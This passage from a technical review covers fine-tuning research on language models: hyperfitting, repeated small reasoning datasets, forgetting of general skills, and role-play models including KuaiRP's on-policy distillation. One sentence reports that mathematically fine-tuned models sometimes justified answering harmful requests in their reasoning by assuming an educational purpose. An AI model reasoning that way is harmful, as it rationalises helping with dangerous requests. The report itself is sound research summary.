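Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. D is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one. D rose by 80.8 in TinyLlama's last layer and by between 18 and 36 in the last layers of three other models.

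Li and colleagues suggest that this wider spread lets the model distinguish words it had previously treated alike. The measurement is consistent with that idea, but it cannot show that the spread causes the new ranking, because the same training could have produced both.

Training only the last five layers with LoRA gave a more practical result. The table shows type-token ratios under greedy decoding.

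| Model | Original | All weights | LoRA, all layers | LoRA, last five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.400 | 0.684 | 0.508 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.315 | 0.434 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.276 | 0.610 | 0.559 | 0.608 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.311 | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.600 |

In three of the four models, training only the last five layers worked about as well as LoRA on every layer, or better. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, it took 10.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 14.4 for LoRA and 20.7 for training all the weights. The exception was TinyLlama, which lost most of its gain when the team trained only the last layers.

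Qwen2.5 is a different kind of exception. Hyperfitting all its weights hardly reduced the repetition of two-word sequences, from 0.660 to 0.652, whereas training only the last five layers reduced it to 0.213. The authors think that freezing the earlier layers protects them from harmful changes. They may be right, but they did not report training five early or middle layers for comparison. The result shows that training the last layers is often sufficient, but leaves open whether the change can also happen in other layers.

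Nonsense can also have a high type-token ratio, so Li and colleagues added MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. On LLaMA 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, greedy decoding scored between 0.01 and 0.08 before hyperfitting and usually above 0.8 afterwards. A recent sampling method called min-p scored about 0.7. However, LLaMA 3.2 3B scored only 0.27 after training on fiction, even though its type-token ratio there was good, at 0.65.

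Most of the improvement may also come well before the loss reaches zero. The type-token ratio had nearly doubled by epoch 20 and usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140, so at least the last 120 of the 260 epochs brought little benefit.

### Knowledge and use in assistants

Fluent text can be inaccurate. In one example from Carlsson and colleagues, the models continued a Wikipedia passage about John Breckinridge, an American senator, and the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution. The original Llama 3.1 8B's continuation correctly dated the amendment's ratification to 1804, but it also had Breckinridge fighting in the War of 1812, six years after his death. The hyperfitted model's continuation wrongly dated ratification to December 1805 and included an invented Senate vote of 32 to 22.

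Benchmark scores suggest that hyperfitting causes some forgetting. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.4% to 58.9%, and its instruction-tuned version from 68.5% to 63.1%. DeepSeek lost only about two points. A loss of about six points is considerable when the benefit is less repetitive prose, though Carlsson and colleagues describe the decline as slight.

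Hyperfitting had mixed results on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether film reviews were positive without any examples in the prompt, hyperfitting reduced its accuracy from 84.7% to 39.3%, which is worse than guessing. With a few examples, it scored about 90% both before and after hyperfitting. This suggests that the hyperfitted model could still recognise a positive review but no longer reliably answered in the expected form.

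In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar hidden drawback in models trained on worked mathematics solutions. They compared checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B after 3 and 10 epochs. The 10-epoch checkpoint had a much higher perplexity on GSM8K's school problems but solved slightly more of them, 76.4% against 75.6%. On six problem sets outside the training domain, its average accuracy was 2.1 points lower. It was also more sensitive to harmless changes in the prompt. When a phrase such as "That's a great question!" was added, its GSM8K accuracy fell to an average of 72.4%, compared with 74.1% for the 3-epoch checkpoint.

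Ruan and colleagues also report that the later checkpoint gave less varied answers. Hyperfitting may have the same drawback, even though it makes each text less repetitive. Hyperfitted models concentrate so much probability on one token that random sampling may produce nearly the same text every time. That would be a problem for a role-playing service that offers users several alternative replies.

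The benefit is probably much smaller for assistants than the main results suggest, because instruction tuning already prevents most loops. Under greedy decoding, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a type-token ratio of 0.56 on the longer texts, compared with 0.35 for the pretrained version. Hyperfitting raised both to about 0.62. The team did not collect human ratings for the hyperfitted instruction-tuned model or test whether it still followed instructions.

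Loops remain a problem in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen warns users not to use greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions". In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model whose solutions it had trained on.

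Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning. If a model has not learned which step comes next, it may spread its probability over many possible steps, and restating an earlier fact then becomes the most probable choice. Raising the temperature breaks the loop but does not change how the model ranks the possible steps, so the small model's answers remain longer than those of the model it learned from. Hyperfitting changes the ranking, but neither hyperfitting study tested it on a reasoning model. Replacing a repeated sentence with a new one would help only if the new sentence were also the right next step.

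## Repeating a few hundred reasoning examples many times

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text over the same number of updates, which neither LIMA nor the hyperfitting study did. The reasoning models trained many times on a small set of worked solutions clearly outperformed those trained once on a much larger set.

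The "CoT" in the title stands for chain of thought, the steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. These steps often run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and checks. Developers usually get training examples by having a stronger model solve problems and keeping its reasoning. Generating and checking these solutions is expensive, so it is useful to know how few are enough.

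### LIMO and s1

Two teams had already applied LIMA's idea to reasoning in early 2025, both by fine-tuning the assistant Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,000 questions, repeated 5 times, with solutions from Google's Gemini. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 817 problems, repeated 15 times, with solutions from people and several models.

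| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 team: none | – | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 team: selected set | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| s1 team: random set from the same pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| s1 team: whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| LIMO team: none | – | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO team: selected set | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| LIMO team: OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
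| LIMO team: NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |

AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The two teams' AIME scores for the untuned model differ by ten points, probably in part because the s1 team took one greedy answer per problem while the LIMO team averaged over 16 randomly sampled answers. Because of this gap, only rows from the same team are comparable.

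Both teams selected hard problems. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose questions from across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. They did not require the solutions to be correct, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the final set as correct.

Ye and colleagues argue that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it, which is close to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. To test this, they trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. It has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on less mathematical data, of lower quality, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME.

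LIMO's comparison with larger sets is weaker evidence about size than it seems, because the sets also differ in quality. Poor solutions evidently do harm however many there are, since training on NuminaMath made the model worse than no training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that training on NuminaMath solutions lowered the MATH500 score of another model, Qwen3-14B, from 77.8% to 74.8%.

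The s1 comparison is fairer because the 1,000 questions came from the pool of 59,000. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of training on the whole pool runs from −13 to +20 percentage points, so the other 58,000 examples may have been useless or quite valuable. Muennighoff and colleagues also report that a model of the same size, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it.

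The s1 model is also known for budget forcing, a way of controlling how long it reasons. If the model stops too early, the software replaces the end marker with the word "Wait". If the model runs too long, the software ends the reasoning and makes it answer. Muennighoff and colleagues report that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, up to 56.7% on AIME. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of that rise to the length limit, which lowers accuracy at short lengths. The s1 team's figures fit this criticism, since adding "Wait" twice solved one more AIME problem and left the MATH500 score unchanged. The criticism does not affect the result with 1,000 examples.

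Neither team reported how the number of epochs affected its results. The s1 team's run on the whole pool used 56 times as much compute as its run on 1,000 examples, so the two runs probably made about the same number of passes over their data, with far more updates in the larger run.

### A fixed number of updates

Kopiczko and colleagues trained on one example at a time. The number of updates is then simply the number of epochs multiplied by the number of examples:

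$$\text{updates} = \text{epochs} \times \text{examples}$$

A budget of 51,200 updates allows one pass through 51,200 examples or 32 passes through 1,600. The team took the examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which covers mathematics, programming, precise instructions and conversation. They left out examples longer than 10,000 tokens. Each smaller set was a subset of the next larger one.

They fine-tuned three pretrained models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests. Every run lasted 51,200 updates.

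| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well after 32 passes through 1,600 examples as after one pass through 51,200, and the gain held with as few as 400 examples. Its held-out loss rose substantially with more passes, so a developer who chose models by held-out loss would have missed the best ones.

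Too much repetition can hurt performance. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128, which was still better than its 8.4% after one epoch.

The choice of learning rate makes the result more convincing. For each model, the team picked the rate that worked best in the one-epoch run and used it for all the others, which should favour the one-epoch run. However, they trained each configuration only once, and two of the three tests have 30 problems each. They also used a batch size of one, whereas most developers average over many examples before each update. A repetition advantage that existed only at that batch size would be of little practical use. Small batches don't inherently make training less effective. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), models trained with batches of 16 generally learned a new task about as well as those trained with larger batches,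 or better, as long as the learning rate was low enough to avoid severe forgetting.

### Memorisation as a stopping signal

Held-out loss is a poor guide to how long to train here, so Kopiczko and colleagues propose using token accuracy, which needs only training data. It is the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranks first, and they measured it on 200 training examples. In Olmo3-7B it was 75.7% after one epoch, 92.2% after 8, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32, and it depended much more on the number of epochs than on the number of examples. Performance stopped improving roughly when the model had memorised its training set, so they suggest adding epochs until token accuracy is nearly perfect.

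Qwen3-8B did best at a token accuracy of 97.7%, and Qwen3-4B at 96.1%. By the time Qwen3-4B reached 99.9%, after 16 epochs, its score had fallen by more than three points. Stopping somewhere above 95% looks safer than waiting for 100%.

The team also never used the signal to stop a run. Each row in the table is a separate run, and its learning rate fell gradually until the run's planned end. If a developer interrupts a long run when token accuracy reaches 97%, the learning rate will still be fairly high, and the model may be worse than one from a run planned to end there.

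### Weak teachers, wrong answers and forgetting

Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether the benefit of repetition depends on good examples. They had two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems, and then trained Olmo3-7B on each model's solutions.

| Source of the solutions | 6,400 updates: one epoch | 6,400 updates: best run | 25,600 updates: one epoch | 25,600 updates: best run |
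|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.2% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6% | 26.1% | 13.3% | 35.5% |

Repetition helped with either teacher, since the best runs all had 16 or 32 epochs. Quadrupling the number of updates helped only with the stronger teacher, so a developer with mediocre solutions seems to gain little from adding more of them.

The team also split the stronger teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was right and trained on each group separately. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, against 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on right ones. On AIME 2025 it scored slightly lower, 33.3% against 34.2%. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which may be more instructive. A long solution can also contain many sound steps before an error. *Supervised Fine-Tuning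 for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early experiment in which disrupting the structure of the reasoning did more damage than corrupting its content. This result and s1's many wrong answers suggest that the models mainly learn how to approach a problem.

Repetition caused less forgetting than training once on more examples, at least on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Kopiczko and colleagues compared many epochs on 200 examples with one epoch on larger sets, at equal numbers of updates, and both lowered Olmo3-7B's score. They call repetition a strictly better trade-off, but one knowledge test is not enough to support that claim. MMLU compares the probabilities of the answer options, so it would not detect whether a model had become worse at conversation or at following instructions.

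### How much of the gain is learning to stop

One-epoch models finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while 32-epoch models finished 89%. No training example was longer than 10,000 tokens, so every unfinished answer was at least three times as long as any of them. A model scores zero on a question if it doesn't reach an answer, however well it reasons.

Overall accuracy is therefore the share of answers the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. An appendix gives both figures for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, with four attempts at each of 198 questions.

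| Epochs × examples | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy and the share of finished answers both tripled, while accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. Finishing more answers can therefore account for the whole gain on this test.

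Reasoning may have improved more than the last column shows, though. The one-epoch model probably finished the easier questions more often. If so, its 43.0% comes from an easier set of questions than the 40.6% of the 16-epoch model, which finished nearly everything. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guesses on the one-epoch model's 548 unfinished answers would have added about 137 correct ones and raised its score to 31%. By this rough calculation, guessing would close most of the 27-point gap and leave about ten points that better reasoning might explain. A cleaner test would cut off the unfinished reasoning and force an answer, as budget forcing does, but the team did not report one.

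Ren and colleagues' observations also suggest that the models learned to stop. In their runs, answers grew much longer early in training and then shortened, and scores tended to be lowest when answers were longest. Early checkpoints kept exploring unproductive paths, while later ones reached higher accuracy with less text.

Learning to finish is useful, because a response that never ends gives no usable answer, but the benefit is narrower than the headline scores suggest. It also makes the success of 400 examples less surprising, because ending a chain of thought is a convention of format, like the layouts that LIMA learned from six examples.

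### Repetition with larger batches and more data

Ren and colleagues independently replicated the result at a more usual batch size. In every run, they fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B for 640 updates on long mathematics solutions with checked answers.

| | Before | 20,480 examples, 1 epoch | 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 20,480 examples, 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per update | – | 32 | 32 | 256 |
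| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| GPQA | 44.1% | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| Following precise instructions | 64.2% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |

Repetition again scored higher with the same amount of computing, by 13.7 points on AIME, so the advantage does not depend on a batch size of one. Repeating the full set eight times, shown in the last column, gave the best scores of all but took eight times as much computing as either of the other runs. If a developer already has 20,000 good solutions and enough computing power, it makes sense to repeat all of them.

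These models trained only on mathematics but also improved at science and programming. Even training on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Weaker models gained less from the same data or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. The trained models also became less safe, sometimes justifying answers to harmful requests in their reasoning, for instance by supposing an educational purpose. This decline in safety was much smaller when the team removed the chains of thought from the training data.

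Ren and colleagues had to train aggressively to produce clear overfitting. Sixteen epochs with a gradually falling learning rate did no harm. When they doubled the rate and held it constant, scores dropped even in mathematics and the answers grew longer again.

### Fragility under later training

A reasoning model usually goes through further training, and repetition may cause harm that appears only then. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base with LoRA on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, in three ways with equal numbers of updates. Sheikh then trained each model for one epoch on 8,544 everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

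| Training on solutions | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about 8 times each | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, about 8 times each, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% |

The first two models were equally good until the later training, when the one that had seen repeated solutions lost about nine points. The third model saw the same few problems just as often but never the same text twice, and it lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the wording of the solutions. In a harsher test, with 20 updates at three times the learning rate, the first model fell to 59.3% while the other two held steady. In that test, a model that had seen its solutions five times, as in s1, lost 9.5 points, and one that had seen them about three times lost almost nothing.

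The ability was still there, since five updates of reasoning training after the harsher test brought nearly all of it back. Sheikh also found ways to reduce the damage, such as mixing a few of the original solutions into the later training, or merging the LoRA weights into the model and starting a new set. Starting a new set prevented the loss caused by the everyday instructions but not the loss caused by the harsher test.

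The direction of the effect held in repeated runs and in two other models, but its size varied almost fivefold. Sheikh used LoRA for all the reasoning training, whereas s1 and LIMO updated all the weights, so the s1 and LIMO models may behave differently. Still, the finding agrees with *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, where models fine-tuned for more epochs gained less from later reinforcement learning. The harm from repetition can therefore be missed if a model is tested only straight after fine-tuning.

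### Tasks on which fresh examples win

Sheikh's model could already solve the mathematics problems, and training mostly taught it to reason before answering. For a skill the model lacked, repeating a few examples worked less well than showing it many examples once. Sheikh trained the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 by a written method. Its accuracy was 0.2% before training, 66.3% after seeing many worked examples once, and 37.9% after seeing a few about eight times each. This result supports Kopiczko and colleagues' suggestion that repetition may bring out abilities the pretrained model already has.

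The effect of repetition also depends on how the solutions are written. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on artificial arithmetic problems and tested them on longer ones. Going through 6,000 examples 64 times instead of once improved results when the solutions listed every operation but left out intermediate results, and worsened them when the solutions skipped operations. When a solution skips operations, a model can fit it by memorising the result, which doesn't help on a longer problem.

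Ordinary business tasks seem to gain little from repetition. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four customers' datasets. Beyond about two epochs, held-out loss rose, judged output quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding examples lowered the loss but did not make more epochs worthwhile.

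Nobody has established why repetition helps where it does. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in small networks learning artificial tasks from scratch. They attribute it to chance imbalances in a small sample, which make some layers grow faster and so speed up learning. A small set with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, which suggests that the content of the examples was not responsible. Adjusting the learning rates or starting weights of individual layers removed much of the advantage. If the same holds for large pretrained models, which the team did not test, better training settings might make a single pass through fresh data work as well as repetition.

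### The size of current fine-tuning sets

Large developers still fine-tune on far more than a few hundred examples. Kopiczko and colleagues note that the makers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned it for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and that DeepSeek trained R1 for two or three epochs on a large curated set before reinforcement learning. An assistant needs examples of many kinds of request, and three reasoning tests do not measure how well it handles that range.

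Olmo 3's training budget was also about 80 times the largest that Kopiczko and colleagues tried, since two passes through 2 million examples amount to about 4 million presentations. If 16 epochs were still the right number at that scale, the same budget would cover about 250,000 examples, an eighth of what Olmo 3 used but hundreds of times more than the 400 that were enough for Olmo3-7B on the three reasoning tests.

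## Role-playing models since Character-LLM and the general skills they lose

Character-LLM's approach of training one model per character is impractical for a service that offers thousands of characters. Later developers trained one model on many characters and described each character in the prompt. Unlike a model trained only to play Beethoven, such a model must generalise to characters it did not train on, because users will ask for them. Developers also want it to keep its other skills. A game character, for instance, may need to call software tools to trigger events in the game.

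### One model for many characters

In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on about 306,000 dialogues with 20,000 synthetic characters. On PersonaGym, a benchmark with its own 200 personas, the tuned model scored 4.52 out of 5, about the same as two versions of GPT-4o that were only prompted (4.48 and 4.53). The untuned 8B model already scored 4.45, and a prompted LLaMA-3 70B scored 4.58, so using the larger model raised the score about twice as much as tuning did.

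Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations involving 17,966 characters from 771 well-known novels and other books. The spoken lines come from the books, but Claude inferred some of the actions and private thoughts from the context. The team fine-tuned the 8B and 70B versions of LLaMA 3.1 to generate each character's lines, given the scene and a profile of the character.

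The test had 200 conversations from the last tenth of the books, half of them from books that the team had kept out of training. The model under test played every character in a scene, and GPT-4o compared the result with the original and listed its flaws. Each flaw had a severity v from 1 to 5, and the score for a conversation of n messages was:

$$\text{score} = 100 - 5\sum v + 1.5\,n$$

The last term compensates for the greater chance of flaws in long conversations. For example, a ten-message conversation with two flaws, of severity 3 and 4, would score 100 − 35 + 15 = 80. GPT-4o scored four aspects separately, including fidelity to the character, and the team averaged the four scores. Three people also rated 60 of the conversations from 1 to 10, with one person rating each conversation.

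| Model | GPT-4o's score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, prompted | 52.99 | 3.60 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.45 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, prompted | 55.49 | – |
| CoSER 70B | 59.06 | 6.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 57.22 | 6.20 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 59.95 | 4.97 |

Tuning added about 3.5 points at both sizes. The judges disagreed on whether the large tuned model beat the best prompted one. GPT-4o ranked itself first, while the human raters ranked it well behind both CoSER 70B and Claude. The CoSER team suspect that GPT-4o favours its own writing.

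The team report consistent trends for books inside and outside the training set, so the skill seems to carry over to characters outside the fine-tuning data. But they chose the books from a reader-voted list of the best ever written, and LLaMA's pretraining data probably included many of these characters. PersonaGym's personas may be a stricter test of whether the skill carries over to characters the model has never seen, and the gain there was small.

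CoSER also made better use of private thoughts, which had slipped into Cleopatra's conversation in Character-LLM. The team trained its models on versions of each scene with and without thoughts, so that users can turn them off. Training without any thoughts lowered the 70B model's score from 59.06 to 56.04.

If prompting a strong model works nearly as well, developers need another reason to tune, such as cost or stability. An 8B model is much cheaper to run than a 70B one. *Open Character Training* (2025), which trained 11 example personas into three open models, reports that trained personas were more robust than prompted ones.

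### New users, new characters and new dialogues

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, asked which kind of novelty does most harm. They fine-tuned eleven Qwen and LLaMA models on about 5,300 short dialogues between users described in English and real people, such as the pianist Yiruma. They then changed one part of the situation at a time:

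- user shift: the users have German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds
- character shift: the characters are fictional and come from literature, film, theatre or games
- dialogue shift: the conversation combines two earlier ones, or a small change in the last question calls for a different answer, as when a user who planned a "travel blog" now plans a "poetry blog"

Their measure uses mutual information, which is the amount that knowing the input (user, character and dialogue so far) tells one about the reply. For N inputs x and replies y, they estimate it as:

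$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p(y_i\mid x_j)$$

The first term is high if each reply is probable after its own input, and the second is high if the reply is just as probable after any other input. If Yiruma's reply about a Korean river has a log-probability of −40 after the right conversation and −55 after an average one, it contributes about 15. A reply such as "How interesting!" contributes almost nothing because it fits almost any conversation.

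Li and colleagues subtract the mutual information of the reference replies from that of the model's replies, which gives a quality score. The drop in this score between familiar and shifted data is their measure of failure to generalise, called R-EMID:

$$\text{R-EMID} = (\hat I_{\text{model}}-\hat I_{\text{reference}})_{\text{familiar}}-(\hat I_{\text{model}}-\hat I_{\text{reference}})_{\text{shifted}}$$

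The "R" stands for reasoning. Before the probabilities are estimated, a separate model writes notes on what a good reply should contain for the given user and character. Across 121 combinations of model and test set, the measure correlated strongly with AI judges' verdicts when it used these notes, but only weakly when it didn't.

They also derive a limit on how large the drop can be:

$$\text{R-EMID} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\hat H\left(\sqrt{D_{\text{user}}}+\sqrt{D_{\text{character}}}+\sqrt{D_{\text{dialogue}}}\right)+8\Delta^{1/4}$$

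Each D is the distance between training and test data for one part of the input. Ĥ is the greatest uncertainty about the reply, and Δ reflects how much the model's replies differ from the reference replies. The proof leaves out non-negative terms for how the three parts depend on one another, so the formula is better read as an approximation than as a guaranteed limit.

User shift gave the worst results. For a tuned Qwen3-4B, the estimated limit was 0.112 to 0.115 for the five groups of users, 0.108 to 0.109 for fictional characters and 0.101 for the new dialogues. Quality scores from AI judges also fell most under user shift.

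The ranking partly reflects how the team built the tests. A user with a German background writes in German and gets German replies, so user shift changes the language of the whole conversation. By the team's figures, user shift moved the dialogues further from the training data (0.36 to 0.41) than dialogue shift did (0.25). The study is good evidence that role-play tuning in English transfers poorly to other languages, but weaker evidence on whether an unfamiliar English-speaking user is harder to serve than an unfamiliar character.

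The team also compared training methods, and only reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning consistently improved generalisation. Adding about 3,000 synthetic dialogues helped in some tests but not others, and training on a stronger model's reasoning gave worse results than plain fine-tuning.

### KuaiRP and the loss of tool calling

The models described so far learned to play any character, but a game studio wants a model that has memorised one fictional world, which is closer to Character-LLM. Gan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and describe them in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*. They wanted a small model that could run on a single consumer graphics card, follow simple prompts and recall details of the game's world without looking them up.

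They wrote 25 characters, 12 from the novel the game is based on and 13 they invented, each in one version for male players and one for female players. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller Qwen model played ten types of player. Hidden instructions made the player change the subject, make typing errors, ask about the game's world, call for tools or try to make the character break role. Dialogues ran from 5 to 25 turns, because models trained only on 15-turn dialogues had got worse in long conversations.

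The prompt template has a section on what the character knows and does not know, which serves the same purpose as the protective scenes in Character-LLM's training. The team also removed any line of a character's profile that the dialogue never illustrated, so that the model would not learn to ignore the profile.

The team then ran supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B for only two epochs. They tried LoRA, which overfitted less and picked up the format easily but hardly learned the facts of the game's world, so they trained all the weights instead. Next, they used reinforcement learning to fix replies that were too long, badly formatted or repetitive. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it passed all three checks and 0 otherwise.

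The model became much worse at calling tools, even though its training was short and used varied data. The scores below come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose overall score also includes harder tasks.

| Tool-calling test | Original Qwen3-8B | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24.83 | 12.53 | 12.55 |
| One call, one tool available | 75.83 | 71.92 | 71.33 |
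| One call, several tools available | 95.50 | 94.50 | 96.00 |
| Several calls at once | 93.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No suitable tool, so no call | 79.69 | 8.96 | 9.00 |

The model seems not to have forgotten how tools work, since it could still choose a tool and fill in a single call almost as well as before. But it had stopped making several calls at once, and it usually called a tool even when none was suitable. Training may have overridden its old habits with new ones from the game dialogues, where tool calls came one at a time and always had a purpose.

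### Putting the role-play back into the original model

Gan and colleagues did not try to mend the damaged model. They used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B, the student. The method is called on-policy distillation. "Distillation" means training one model to imitate another, and "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the student itself. In the first stage, each round works as follows:

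1. The student receives a role-play prompt and writes a reply.
2. The teacher reads the reply and computes how probable it would have found each token at that point.
3. Each token receives a reward, which compares the two models' probabilities.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

For token y_t after the preceding text s_t, the reward is:

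$$r_t=\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If both models give a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is zero and the token has almost no effect. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to produce it. The student changes only where its own output differs from the teacher's, so most of its behaviour stays the same.

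The drawback of this gentle training is that if a city in the game was missing from the student's earlier training data, the student will almost never write its name, so the teacher cannot reward it for doing so. After the first stage, the student played its characters well but answered only 9.52% of questions about the game's world correctly.

The second stage therefore uses only prompts about the game's world, and a stronger signal. The student still writes the reply, but at each position it now learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 64 favourite tokens:

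$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})=\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives the city's name a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, that one token adds about 6.1 to the loss. To reduce this loss, the student has to raise the name's probability, even though it would almost never have written the name on its own.

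A further problem arises when the student's reply wanders into text that the teacher would never have written, because the teacher's predictions there are unreliable. The team reduces the weight of each position according to how much the two models have already disagreed in that reply:

$$w_t=\max\left(0.05,\;e^{-0.1\,c_t}\right)$$

Here c_t is the sum of the divergences at all earlier positions. The weight is 0.37 when c_t is 10 and its minimum, 0.05, when c_t is 30 or more.

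| | Original | Teacher | Student after stage 1 | Student after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, overall | 24.83 | 12.55 | 24.83 | 24.78 |
| Several calls at once | 93.00 | 0.50 | 93.00 | 93.50 |
| Knowledge of the game's world | 1.90 | 34.29 | 9.52 | 32.86 |
| Staying in character, the game's characters | 85.14 | 90.61 | 90.12 | 92.08 |
| Staying in character, whole benchmark | 85.30 | 86.02 | 86.56 | 86.07 |

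The final student has nearly as much knowledge of the game as its teacher and calls tools as well as the original model. The role-play skill could therefore be transferred to an undamaged model without the teacher's loss of general ability. Gan and colleagues conclude that this loss is reversible, which is less exact because the student never had it. They report no general ability other than tool calling, so the student may have changed in ways that this benchmark does not measure.

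The reduced weights may not be essential. The 8B model scored 32.86 for knowledge of the game's world both with and without them, although the team credits them with recovering that knowledge. They raised its score for staying in character from 90.02 to 92.08, but scores vary by about that much between repeated runs. In a 4B model, they raised the knowledge score from 17.14 to 20.00.

As the last row of the table shows, training improved the portrayal of the game's own characters by about seven points, but raised the average over the whole benchmark by less than one. Stronger models may gain even less. When the team repeated the process with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which already stayed in character very well, they saw no comparable improvement. They blame their training dialogues, which an older Claude model wrote.

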